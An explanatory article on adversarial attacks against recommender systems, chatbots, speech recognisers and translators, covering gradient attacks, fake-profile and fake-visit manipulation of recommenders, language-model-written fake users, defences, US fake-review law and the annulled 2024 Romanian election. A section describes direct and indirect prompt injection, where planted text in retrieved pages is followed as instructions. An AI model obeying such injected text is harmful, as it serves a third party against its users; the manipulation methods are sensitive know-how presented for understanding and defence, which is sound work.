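# Attacks on recommender systems, chatbots, speech recognition and machine translation

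## How the four systems work and what counts as an attack

An adversarial attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it produce a wrong or unwanted output by manipulating the data that goes into it, rather than by breaking into the computer it runs on. The best-known attacks target image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories such as "panda" or "stop sign". Similar attacks exist for recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a website shows each visitor; conversational agents (chatbots); speech recognisers, which turn recordings into text; and machine translators. Text was an early target. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace attacks on spam filters to 2004, nine years before the work that made image classifiers the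 standard test case.

### What each system takes in and gives out

A recommender starts from a record of users' ratings, clicks, likes and purchases, sometimes with the text and pictures that describe each item. The record is in effect a very large table with a row for every user and a column for every item, and nearly all of it is empty. During training, the model learns a short list of numbers for each user and another for each item, so that combining the two reproduces the entries the table does contain. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) call these lists low-dimensional representations in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*. To make a recommendation, the system combines a user's list with the list for each item the user has not yet seen. This gives a predicted score for each item, and the system shows the user the few items with the highest scores. Operators retrain the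 model as new records come in, so anyone who can open an account can write a small part of the training data.

A chatbot built on a large language model receives a single text containing the operator's instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and the user's newest message, in that order. The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Many chatbots also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a separate program finds documents that match the question and adds them to the same text. In an example from NIST's taxonomy, a user asks a financial assistant for a company's net income and then for its operating cash flow, and the program adds the company's results announcements to the text. The people who wrote those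 announcements have then contributed to the model's input without taking part in the conversation.

A speech recogniser takes in a waveform, a series of air-pressure measurements, typically 16,000 a second. The usual design cuts the series into overlapping slices of a few hundredths of a second and calculates how much energy each slice has at each frequency. A neural network turns the slices into probabilities for letters or pieces of words, and a search procedure assembles the most probable text, perhaps three words for each second of speech.

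A machine translation system takes a sentence in one language and produces a sentence in another. In the standard neural design, an encoder turns the source tokens into lists of numbers that reflect each word's context. A decoder then writes the translation token by token, choosing each one based on the encoded source and the tokens already written, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

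### The adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose to make a model err, although a person would see or hear little or no relevant difference. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the illustration that most introductions still use in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After they added a faint, carefully computed pattern of noise, it labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, as KDnuggets' *Breaking neural networks with adversarial attacks* (2019) recounts. The two pictures look the same to a person.

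Finding one is an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\eta}\; J(\theta,\, x+\eta,\, y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original image as a list of pixel values, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's internal weights and $\eta$ the change the attacker adds. $J$ is the loss, a measure of error that the developers minimized in training and the attacker now maximizes. The condition on the right limits the change to any pixel to at most $\epsilon$. For the panda, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

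Goodfellow and his co-authors solved the problem approximately in a single step, which they named the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The attacker moves every pixel by the full allowance in that direction. The paper uses simple arithmetic to explain why such small changes are enough. Suppose part of the model computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. GoogLeNet's input has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, so a shift of 0.007 in each could add up to roughly a thousand times the average weight. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect on average, because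 its contributions to the sum cancel out. On handwritten digits, with a larger limit that still left the digits readable, the one-step method raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger network to 89.4%.

An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer $t$ *minimises* $J(\theta, x+\eta, t)$ under the same limit, the form that *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a survey, gives for targeted attacks. Both versions carry over to other kinds of data once each symbol has a new meaning:

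| Part of the formula | Image | Ratings | Words | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input $x$ | Pixel values | The table of users and items | A sequence of tokens | The measurements that make up a waveform |
| Change $\eta$ | Small shifts in many pixels | Added users with invented records | Swapped, misspelt, added or deleted words | A second, fainter waveform on top of the first |
| Limit $\epsilon$ | Largest shift in one pixel | Number of false users and of ratings from each | Number of edits, or a requirement that the meaning stay the same | Loudness of the addition relative to the original |
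| Loss $J$ | Error on the correct label | Error of the recommendations, or the target item's distance from the top of the lists | Error on the correct reply or translation | Error on the correct transcript |

Attacks on audio are the most similar to attacks on images, because an attacker can change each measurement slightly and use the gradient to choose the changes. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so an attacker must choose among whole-word changes. A limit on these changes is also harder to define, because deleting "not" is a tiny edit that reverses the meaning of a sentence.

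Recommenders differ more deeply. The false records do their work only after the operator has trained on them, so the problem has two levels, which Wang and colleagues write as

$$\max_{D_M}\; L_{\text{attack}}(D, D_M, \Theta^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} L_{\text{rec}}\big(f_\theta(D, D_M)\big)$$

$D$ is the genuine data and $D_M$ the malicious data. In the inner problem, on the right, the operator finds the weights $\Theta^*$ that best fit everything in the database. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the malicious data so that the resulting model serves the attack. In principle, the attacker has to retrain the model to see the effect of each candidate set of false users, and attackers put much of their ingenuity into avoiding this retraining.

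### The attacker's choices

NIST's current taxonomy, published in March 2025, sorts attacks by the kind of system, the stage at which the attacker intervenes, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It lists three goals for every system: disrupting the service (an availability breakdown), making it produce outputs that suit the attacker, such as false transcripts or rigged recommendations (an integrity violation), and extracting private information. For systems that generate text or images, it adds a fourth, misuse, in which users get around an operator's restrictions on outputs.

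*Evasion* attacks a trained model through its input, as with the panda. *Poisoning* attacks a system through the data it learns from. NIST uses the word only for attacks on training, but a wider usage also covers documents that a system retrieves, or notes that it stores, while in operation. The wider usage is hard to avoid for chatbots, because a planted web page can change their answers without any retraining. NIST classifies that case under the attacker's control of outside resources.

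Attackers also differ in what they know. In a *white-box* attack, they have the model's weights and can compute the gradient directly. In a *black-box* attack, they can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. NIST uses "gray-box" for cases in between, such as when the attacker knows a model's design but not its weights. A black-box attacker can still estimate the gradient by trying small changes to the input if the service returns confidence scores. If it returns only a final label, the attacker can still search along the boundary between two labels. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques against classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Researchers use white-box experiments mainly to establish the worst case, since few outsiders have the weights of a commercial system.

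A *targeted* attack tries to produce one chosen output, while an untargeted attack tries to cause any error. In recommenders, a seller who wants one product promoted would use a targeted attack, and a competitor who wants the whole site to recommend badly would use an untargeted one. An attacker can compute a new change for each input or look for a *universal perturbation*, one fixed change that works when added to many different inputs. A universal perturbation takes more work to find but can be prepared in advance. This matters for live speech, because the attacker cannot compute a change for a sentence the speaker has not finished.

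### Surrogates, transfer and the testing of defences

An attacker without access to a model can prepare the attack on a stand-in, called a *surrogate model*, and then try it on the real system. If the attack works there too, it is said to *transfer*. Some attackers train the surrogate to imitate the real system's answers. Others train several models on public data and look for a change that fools all of them. Attacks transfer because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between categories. According to Vassilev and colleagues, how well an attack transfers also depends on how vulnerable the target is and how complex the surrogate is.

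Goodfellow and colleagues measured how well attacks transferred between an ordinary digit classifier and one hardened by *adversarial training*, which adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. Direct attacks with the one-step method fooled the hardened network 17.9% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the ordinary network. Examples prepared on the ordinary network fooled the hardened one 19.6% of the time. Knowing the hardened network's weights therefore gave the attacker no advantage in this test, though a stronger method than a single gradient step might have made better use of them.

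A defence that stops known attacks may fail against an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. In one study that NIST cites, Florian Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to circumvent 13 published defences. In another, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples. A defence's success against non-adaptive attacks is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

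A *certified defence* comes with a proof that no attack below a stated size can change the output. Randomised smoothing, the best-known method, adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent answer. A small change to the input can shift the vote only by a calculable amount, so a large enough majority guarantees the answer. A defender can protect against poisoning by splitting the training data into separate portions, training one model on each and taking a vote among the models. Suppose 100 such models vote 70 to 30 for the right answer. Each poisoned record is in only one portion and can change at most one vote, so 19 of them cannot change the outcome. Certified defences usually lose some accuracy on ordinary inputs, and the guarantee covers only changes that are below the stated size and of the kind the proof describes.

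### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, someone supplies text or sound as data, and a language model follows it as an instruction. This is possible because operators give the model its instructions and data in the same stream. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes commands typed into a form field. They distinguish direct injection, by the system's own user, from indirect injection, by a third party who plants the instruction in a web page or message that the system later takes in. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for injection by third parties. An injected instruction may be a plain sentence that anyone could read; unlike an adversarial example, it need not be a small or imperceptible change.

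Until about 2023, attacks that put instructions in a system's input were mainly a problem for chatbots. Since then, developers have built language models into the other three kinds of system, so the same type of attack can now be used against all four. Some recommenders pass product descriptions and reviews to a language model that ranks the items, and Wang and colleagues listed attacks on such recommenders in 2024. Audio-language models take in sound without a separate transcription step, so a spoken phrase can act as a command. Translation services increasingly give a general language model the source text along with a request to translate it, and that text can itself contain instructions.

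### How researchers measure success

The usual measure for recommenders is the *hit rate in the top $k$*, which is the share of users whose first $k$ recommendations include the target item. If a product appears in the top ten for 150 of 10,000 users before an attack and for 900 afterwards, its hit rate in the top ten has risen from 1.5% to 9%. An attacker who wants fewer people to see a rival's product tries to lower its hit rate instead.

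Speech researchers measure transcription errors with the *word error rate*, the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words actually spoken. If a speaker says "the meeting with the bank starts at nine tomorrow morning" and the recogniser outputs "the meeting with bank starts at about five tomorrow morning", it has deleted one "the", inserted "about" and substituted "five" for "nine". That is three errors in ten words, or 30%, and the harmless missing article counts as much as the wrong hour. The rate can exceed 100% if there are enough insertions. In a targeted attack, researchers also compare the transcript with the attacker's chosen sentence, and a low error rate in that comparison means the attack succeeded.

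How faint the disturbance is appears in the *signal-to-noise ratio*, which states in decibels how far the original sound exceeds the addition:

$$\text{SNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{added}}}$$

where $A$ is the typical amplitude of each waveform. At 20 decibels the added sound has a tenth of the original's amplitude, at 40 a hundredth, so a higher figure means a fainter disturbance. It is only a rough guide to what people notice. Loud speech can mask a hiss at the same pitch, while the same hiss stands out in a pause.

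A sentence can have many correct translations, so a system's errors can't be counted against a single right answer. BLEU, the traditional automatic score, compares the machine's output with one or more human translations, called references. It takes the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the output that also occur in a reference, combines them by a geometric mean and lowers the result if the output is too short. The scale runs from 0 to 100, and a large fall after a small edit to the source suggests a successful attack. But BLEU is an imprecise measure of an attack's success. A translation that has lost a "not" may still score well because it shares most of its word sequences with the reference, and a correct translation in unusual wording may score badly. If the edit changed the meaning of the source, the old reference is also no longer a valid comparison.

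The *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal, applies to every system, which makes it the easiest figure to misread. Researchers may count any error as a success or only the exact output the attacker wanted, and they may allow one try per input or many. If each try has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten independent tries has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

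## Fake users in recommender systems

In early December 2002, Amazon's page for *Six Steps to Spiritual Revival*, by the American televangelist Pat Robertson, also recommended a sex manual for men. It appeared under "Customers who shopped for this item also shopped for these items", a list that software compiled from visitors' browsing and purchases. *Just How Personal Can You Get?* (2002), a blog post of 7 December, commented on Amazon's software and Robertson's readers. Amazon removed the link. According to Neowin's *Amazon gets naughty!*, which relayed a CNET report, a spokeswoman said the company had investigated and found that the pairing did not come from hundreds of customers looking at both books. A few pranksters probably caused it, though Amazon's statement did not identify anyone or explain how they might have done it.

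Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, reported that Amazon had found abuse of its recommenders at least twice, and that some eBay users bought favourable feedback to improve their reputations. They borrowed the word "shill", meaning someone who poses as a satisfied customer, to describe fake users who enter a recommender system and vouch for an item. Researchers now call the method shilling or fake-profile injection. The motive can also be political, as with the coordinated accounts used during Romania's annulled 2024 presidential election.

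### What a fake user rates

The attacker creates fake accounts and uses each one to give the target item the highest possible rating (a *push* attack) or the lowest (a *nuke* attack). An account that rated nothing else would have little influence, because many recommenders base a user's recommendations on the ratings of users who seem to share their tastes. Each fake account therefore rates some other items too, but leaves most of the catalogue unrated. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, divide these other rated items into selected items, which the attacker picks to make the account resemble real users, and filler items, which add variety.

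In a *random* attack, the attacker draws the fake user's other ratings at random around the average for the whole site. In an *average* attack, the attacker draws each of these ratings around that item's own average, so the fake user looks much more like a typical customer. This requires knowing each item's average, but many sites publish the averages, and anyone can look them up for films on the Internet Movie Database.

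A *bandwagon* attack gives high ratings to a few very popular items. Many people have rated those items, so the fake users overlap with a large part of the site's users, and the attacker needs to know only what is popular. A *segment* attack uses the same method on one audience. To promote a new horror film, the fake users also give high ratings to horror films that fans of the genre already love, so the new film is recommended to the people most likely to watch it. Narrow targeting also attracts less suspicion because it avoids obvious mismatches, such as Lam and Riedl's example of a heavy metal album recommended to a classical music connoisseur.

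### A worked prediction

Many early recommenders predicted ratings from *neighbours*, the users whose past ratings most resemble those of the person in question. Lam and Riedl tested a standard version:

$$p_{u,i} = \bar r_u + \frac{\sum_{v} w_{u,v}\,(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sum_{v} |w_{u,v}|}$$

Here $p_{u,i}$ is the predicted rating of item $i$ by user $u$, and $\bar r_u$ is that user's mean rating. Each neighbour $v$ contributes the difference between their rating of the item and their mean rating. The weight $w_{u,v}$ is the correlation between the two users' past ratings, which gives the most weight to the people who agree with $u$ most often.

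Take a user whose mean is 3.5. Two real neighbours, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, each rated a film one point below their own means. The prediction is

$$3.5 + \frac{0.8(-1)+0.6(-1)}{0.8+0.6} = 3.5 - 1 = 2.5$$

An attacker now adds three fake neighbours, each with a weight of 0.7, who rated the film 1.5 points above their means:

$$3.5 + \frac{-1.4 + 3(0.7)(1.5)}{1.4 + 3(0.7)} = 3.5 + \frac{1.75}{3.5} = 4.0$$

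The real neighbours' opinion of the film hasn't changed, but the system may now put it at the top of this user's list instead of leaving it out.

The formula also shows that the attack weakens when more real neighbours have rated the film. If ten real neighbours with an average weight of 0.7 had disliked it by the same margin, the three fake ones would have raised the prediction only to about 3.1. New and obscure items, which few people have rated, should therefore be the easiest to manipulate, as Lam and Riedl expected. An account that gives everything five stars achieves nothing, because its rating of the target equals its own mean.

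Lam and Riedl ran their attacks on almost a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site that their research group operates. They chose 22 target films, which had between 0 and 2,654 ratings each, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake users. They tried each attack on two recommenders. The *user-user* recommender is the one in the example, with at most 20 neighbours. The *item-item* recommender predicts a user's rating of a film from that user's ratings of the most similar films. The table gives results for push attacks. Its last column is calculated from the percentage changes that Lam and Riedl report.

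| Recommender | Attack | Fake users | Average rise in predicted rating (scale of 1 to 5) | Target films in an average user's top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-user | None | 0 | – | 0.57 |
| User-user | Random | 25 | 0.50 | 4.6 |
| User-user | Random | 100 | 0.83 | 10.0 |
| User-user | Average | 25 | 1.03 | 7.9 |
| User-user | Average | 100 | 1.30 | 11.5 |
| Item-item | None | 0 | – | 0.24 |
| Item-item | Random | 25 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
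| Item-item | Random | 100 | 0.07 | 0.8 |
| Item-item | Average | 25 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| Item-item | Average | 100 | 0.47 | 0.5 |

Adding 25 fake users, one for every 300 genuine ones, to the user-user recommender put about eight of the 22 target films into the average user's top 40. The item-item recommender held up far better. Its prediction is a weighted average of the user's own ratings, which fake accounts can't add to. They can only change which films the system treats as similar. Lam and Riedl could not explain why random fake users who tried to nuke the target films caused the item-item recommender to recommend those films more often.

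These attacks were crude: each fake user rated every film on the site, whereas the average genuine user had rated about 134, and Lam and Riedl made no attempt to hide the attacks. The check operators commonly use, tracking the average gap between predicted and actual ratings, would still have missed them. That gap grew by at most 0.023 of a star, because the attacks had a large effect on only a handful of films and almost none on the rest.

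### Calculating the best fake ratings

Random, average, bandwagon and segment attacks all use fixed rules to generate fake ratings. An attacker with more resources can instead calculate which fake ratings will make the recommender promote the target once the operator retrains it on them. This is the two-level problem from the previous section, and a simplified recommender shows why it is hard.

Give every user a single number $p_u$ and every item a single number $q_i$, and let their product predict how far the user's rating will be above or below average. Training looks for the numbers that best fit the known ratings $r_{u,i}$ (measured from the average), with a penalty $\lambda$ that keeps them small. If the users' numbers stay fixed, the best number for the target item $t$ is

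$$q_t = \frac{\sum_u p_u\, r_{u,t}}{\lambda + \sum_u p_u^2}$$

where the sums cover everyone who rated it. Suppose two genuine users, each with $p_u = 1$, rated it one point below average, and $\lambda = 1$. Then $q_t = -2/3$, and the system won't recommend the item to people like them. Three fake users who also have $p_u = 1$ and rate the item 1.5 points above average change this to $q_t = (-2 + 4.5)/(1 + 5) \approx 0.42$. The item is now above average for the same people.

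The attacker cannot simply give the fake users $p_u = 1$, however. The operator's training works out a fake user's number from everything that account has rated:

$$p_f = \frac{\sum_i q_i\, r_{f,i}}{\lambda + \sum_i q_i^2}$$

The fake user's ratings of other items therefore determine which people it appears to share tastes with, and so whose predicted ratings of the target it will influence. Changing one of those ratings changes $p_f$, which changes $q_t$, which changes the numbers of the genuine users who rated the target, and so on until training settles. To know exactly which way to adjust a fake rating, the attacker has to trace its effects through all these steps, and real recommenders have many numbers for each user and item.

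Attackers can simplify the calculation of fake ratings by treating the numbers that represent genuine users as fixed, tracing only the last few steps of training, or working on a smaller surrogate model. Each shortcut yields the best fake ratings for a model that differs somewhat from the one the operator will end up with. An experiment that relies on shortcuts may therefore understate how much harm a given number of fake users could do. When published tests of what Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, call adversarially learned injection attacks show little harm, the reason may be a poor approximation as much as a robust recommender.

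The calculation also depends on the type of recommender. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* notes that earlier attacks either ignored the algorithm or were optimised for other systems, such as matrix factorisation, the kind simplified above. It designs an attack for recommenders that represent users and items as a network, a type eBay and Huawei's app store have used. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, from 2021, designs one for recommenders built on neural networks, again to get a chosen item recommended to many users.

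It is less clear whether outsiders could carry out such attacks. Gu and colleagues object that the more sophisticated methods rely on genuine users' records, which an attacker usually can't see. Some also need regular feedback from the system under attack, which is rarely available. An attacker can reconstruct part of the records from public reviews, but collecting them takes time, and websites try to block automated collection.

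### Fake visits on live websites

Some recommenders don't need ratings. Amazon's 2002 list used what visitors had looked at. In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) tested how easily an outsider could manipulate such lists on working websites.

A co-visitation recommender counts how often people view two items in the same session. It then scores each pair:

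$$s_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{f(w_i, w_j)}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of joint visits and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are each item's total visits. Dividing by the totals keeps the most popular items from appearing beside everything. According to publications by the two companies, YouTube used the product $w_i w_j$ for $f$, and Amazon's measure works out as the square root of that product. The page for item $i$ then shows the items with the highest scores.

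The division also makes it easier to promote obscure videos with fake visits. Suppose the last video on a list has 10,000 views, of which 60 were joint visits with the video on the page. YouTube's formula ranks candidates by $w_{ij}/w_j$, since $w_i is the same for all of them, and this video scores 0.006. An obscure video with 200 views would overtake it after two fake joint visits, because 2/202 is about 0.01. With the square root, it would take nine. YouTube excluded videos with very few views for this reason, among others that may not be public. If Amazon's list in 2002 worked similarly, a few people clicking back and forth between two slow-selling books could have produced the Robertson pairing.

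Yang and his co-authors attacked YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. On each site they picked 20 items to promote and 20 to demote. A program on a single server opened the target's page and the pages of chosen *anchor* items, one after another, so that the target would appear in the anchors' lists. On the sites for which the team gives a figure, the program made between 2,400 and 3,000 fake joint visits every 12 hours. The team spent about a week estimating information that the sites did not publish, then attacked for three weeks. They paid about $10 a month for a commercial service to disguise where the visits came from.

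On YouTube, each promoted video appeared in the lists of more than 200 other videos on average, and those videos together had over 600,000 views. More than half of the selected anchors eventually showed the target. On Yelp, a promoted restaurant appeared in the lists of more than 20 others, and on LinkedIn a promoted profile gained about 15 places in other people's lists. The attack worked less well on eBay, which gave much more weight to visits from registered users and did not show how many views an item had. Amazon showed the relevant list only for products with very few recent sales. Demotion was harder wherever it used the same method, because the attacker has to promote several rivals to displace one item.

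The attack also worked on personal recommendations. To avoid targeting real people, the team created 25 accounts to act as victims and used the videos these accounts had publicly liked or subscribed to as anchors. The share of accounts that received the target among their top ten recommendations rose with the number of fake joint visits.

This is stronger evidence than an experiment on stored ratings, because the sites' own defences were running. But the scale was modest. On YouTube the team avoided anchors with more than 10,000 views, and popular videos needed many more fake visits. The sites have also had years to change since the team reported its findings to them, so the results are weak evidence of how well the same attack would work today.

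### Credible users written by a language model

Fake users tend to be unconvincing when their ratings are drawn at random. An attacker without access to a site's records can now ask a language model to invent more convincing ones. Gu and colleagues built a system called Agent4SR that does this.

The attack starts from little more than the target item's title and category. The language model first describes the item from general knowledge, then invents a person who would want it, with an age, an occupation, interests and habits such as how often they write reviews. A second query checks whether this person would like the item. If not, the system discards the profile and generates another. The model then picks a varied set from a larger pool of candidates, because many near-identical profiles would attract attention.

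Each invented user then rates and reviews other products. Before every decision, the system shows the model the account's most recent ratings and reviews, along with those it gave to the most similar items. This keeps the account consistent, so that a user who complained about one cheap pair of headphones doesn't praise a nearly identical pair a week later.

The reviews carry part of the attack. The system works features of the target into reviews of unrelated products. If the target is a large curved monitor, for example, a review of a desk might praise how well it suits a wide curved screen. Some recommenders use the text of reviews to judge what an item is like and who would want it, and repeated mentions of this kind could make the monitor seem relevant to people who buy desks. (Recommenders that are themselves built on language models open up further possibilities.)

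Gu and colleagues report that Agent4SR beat existing low-knowledge attacks on several datasets and several types of recommender, with and without reviews, and that its fake users were hard for advanced detection methods to tell from genuine ones. They compared it only with other low-knowledge attacks, so the results don't show that invented users outperform carefully optimised ones. The tests also used research datasets. On a real shopping site, an attacker would still have to open the accounts, get past checks on automated activity and, where only buyers can post reviews, pay for the products. The language model reduces the need for inside information and the effort of writing plausible text.

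### Finding, outvoting or absorbing fake users

An operator can look for odd accounts and remove them. The simple attacks leave obvious traces, such as extreme ratings for one item alongside ratings that follow no recognisable taste or, in Lam and Riedl's attack, a rating for every film listed. Yang and colleagues also suggest watching for an unpopular item that suddenly gains many joint visits, although they lacked the data to test the idea.

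When fake users are rare, most of the accounts a detector flags can be genuine. Suppose a site has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are fake, and a detector finds 90% of the fake ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 900 fake accounts and 9,990 genuine ones. If the operator deletes them all, about 10,000 real customers lose their influence on the recommendations. If it reduces the weight of the flagged accounts instead, the fake ones keep some influence. The operator also cannot set a number of fake users below which the site is certainly safe, because a new attack may leave traces that the detector does not check for.

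Sites can make attacks harder without identifying the attackers. They can require proof that a visitor is human, or give more weight to registered users. They can also publish less information. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, showing view counts only in ranges of 2,000 cut the effect of an attack by about 40%. Visitors lose some information, but the recommendations are no less accurate.

An operator can also use adversarial training, with simulated fake users as the adversarial examples. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (2024), a survey, cites one such defence, *Fight Fire with Fire*. To do this well, the operator has to solve the attacker's two-level problem repeatedly and, like the attacker, may be tempted to take shortcuts. The model also learns to resist the attacks its trainer thought of, so a seller who uses a different attack may still succeed. Like detection,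 adversarial training doesn't guarantee that the system can withstand any particular number of fake users.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe *PORE*, a certified defence, as the first framework for building provably robust recommenders. It can make any existing recommender provably robust. If the resulting system would show a user $N$ items without an attack, PORE guarantees that at least $r$ of them will stay on the list, whatever ratings the fake users give. The value of $r$ depends on the number of fake users, and Jia and colleagues provide an efficient way to compute it for each user.

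The voting scheme from the previous section can give a guarantee of this general kind. Suppose a site trains 100 recommenders on separate groups of users and ranks films by their votes. One film gets 60 votes, and no film outside the final list gets more than 30. If each fake user can switch one vote, 14 of them could at worst reduce the film's total to 46 and raise a rival's to 44, so the film would stay on the list. Films with smaller leads might drop out, and $r$ is the number of films that can't.

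This protection reduces accuracy, because each of the 100 recommenders learns from only a hundredth of the users and the ratings table was already nearly empty. Larger groups give better recommendations, but fewer recommenders then vote, so fewer fake users can change the result. In this example the film is safe against 14 fake users, fewer than the 25 in Lam and Riedl's smallest attack.

Jia and colleagues designed PORE against untargeted attacks, which try to make recommendations worse in general. Its guarantee limits how many of a person's good recommendations an attacker can displace, which is valuable to the operator but may not stop a seller from promoting a product. If $r$ is 8 for a list of ten, an attack may still replace two items, and the seller needs to replace only one. The guarantee comes close to preventing promotion only when $r$ equals $N$.

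### Fake reviews and the law

Customer reviews often include a star rating, so anyone who buys false reviews may also be feeding false ratings to a recommender. Sellers can also get such reviews without paying cash. In recent American cases, regulators have accused sellers of rewarding praise with free products and discounts, or of getting their own employees to write it.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had a rule against fake reviews since 21 October 2024. According to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026), a business may not write, buy, sell or publish a review if the reviewer doesn't exist, never used the product or misrepresents their experience. The rule also prohibits rewards that depend on whether a review is positive or negative, and reviews by insiders who hide their connection to the company. According to Mondaq's *Five Stars, Zero Tolerance*, a business is liable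 for fake reviews if it knew or should have known they were false, and penalties can reach $53,088 per violation. If a court counted each fake review as one violation, a thousand could in theory lead to penalties of over $53 million.

Enforcement started slowly. By late December 2025, the FTC had alleged a breach of the rule in only one case, against Growth Cave (DLA Piper, 2025). That case was mainly about false claims of how much customers could earn, but it also involved testimonials from people who had not disclosed that they worked for the company. The FTC had also sent warning letters to ten companies it did not name.

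The FTC has been less severe on software that writes reviews. In 2024 it banned Rytr, which makes an AI writing assistant, from offering any service that generates customer reviews. LexBlog reports that the FTC later reconsidered the order under the Trump administration's AI policy and set it aside, finding that its own complaint was legally insufficient and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. The rule still covers businesses that use such tools to publish fake reviews.

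In April 2026, the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly make children taller, of using reviews by its own employees and suppliers and offering customers free products or discounts for five-star reviews. MyChesCo's *FTC Bars TruHeight Growth Claims, Imposes $750,000 Payment* reports that the company and its two principals must pay $750,000 in a settlement that also covers the health claims. In May, the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service for allegedly inventing local repair businesses and posting five-star reviews for them. The complaint seeks civil penalties, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*.

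In the largest settlement so far, the fashion retailer Shein agreed in November 2026 to pay $100 million over a complaint that cites the review rule along with other consumer laws, according to Calea Europeană's *Comisia Federală pentru Comerț din SUA*. Los Angeles Times' *Shein to pay $100 million to settle claims it deceived U.S. shoppers* (2026) reports the allegation that Shein automatically approved four- and five-star reviews containing words such as "comfy", but put one- to three-star reviews with similar wording through extra screening that could delay or block them. Shein also allegedly suppressed reviews of items that customers had returned. The payment also covers late deliveries and claims about cotton and suppliers, so it doesn't show what the reviews alone would have cost. Shein admitted no liability, and ConsumerAffairs' *Shein agrees to $100 million settlement over shipping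 and product reviews* adds that a federal judge still has to approve the agreement. If the allegations are true, Shein itself skewed the record by filtering reviews from genuine customers, which a search for fake accounts would not have revealed.

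## TikTok and the annulled Romanian election of 2024

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, an independent ultranationalist with pro-Russian views, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.94% of the vote. Polls in early November put him below 1%, and one taken three or four days before the vote put him at 10.6%, according to the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024). He declared no campaign spending and campaigned almost entirely online, mainly on TikTok. The app had nearly 9 million users in a country of 19 million, according to *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), a report by VIGINUM, the French state agency that monitors foreign digital interference.

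On 4 December, President Klaus Iohannis released declassified notes from the security services. The intelligence service described an aggressive campaign that evaded electoral law and exploited the algorithms of social media platforms. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the first round. According to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis*, the court cited the non-transparent use of digital technology and artificial intelligence, and violations involving "state actors". Other Romanian authorities named Russia.

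On 17 December, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok. *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) lists two subjects: TikTok's policies on political advertising, and its recommender systems, notably the risk of "coordinated inauthentic manipulation or automated exploitation of the service". Romania held a new election in May 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that the authorities barred Georgescu from standing because he had broken the rules in the previous campaign.

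### How coordinated accounts can raise a video

TikTok's main feed, called For You, plays one short video after another. Users give no star ratings, so the recommender infers their tastes from what they watch, like, share and comment on. A simple feed of this type would give each video $v$ a score for each user $u$:

$$s(u,v)=\sum_a w_a\,P(a\mid u,v)$$

Here $P(a\mid u,v)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ will take action $a$ on video $v$, such as liking it or watching it to the end, and $w_a$ is the weight the operator gives that action. TikTok's system is more complicated, and outsiders do not know its weights. But its predictions depend partly on how earlier viewers reacted, so people who control many accounts can influence those predictions, much as fake profiles influence predicted ratings.

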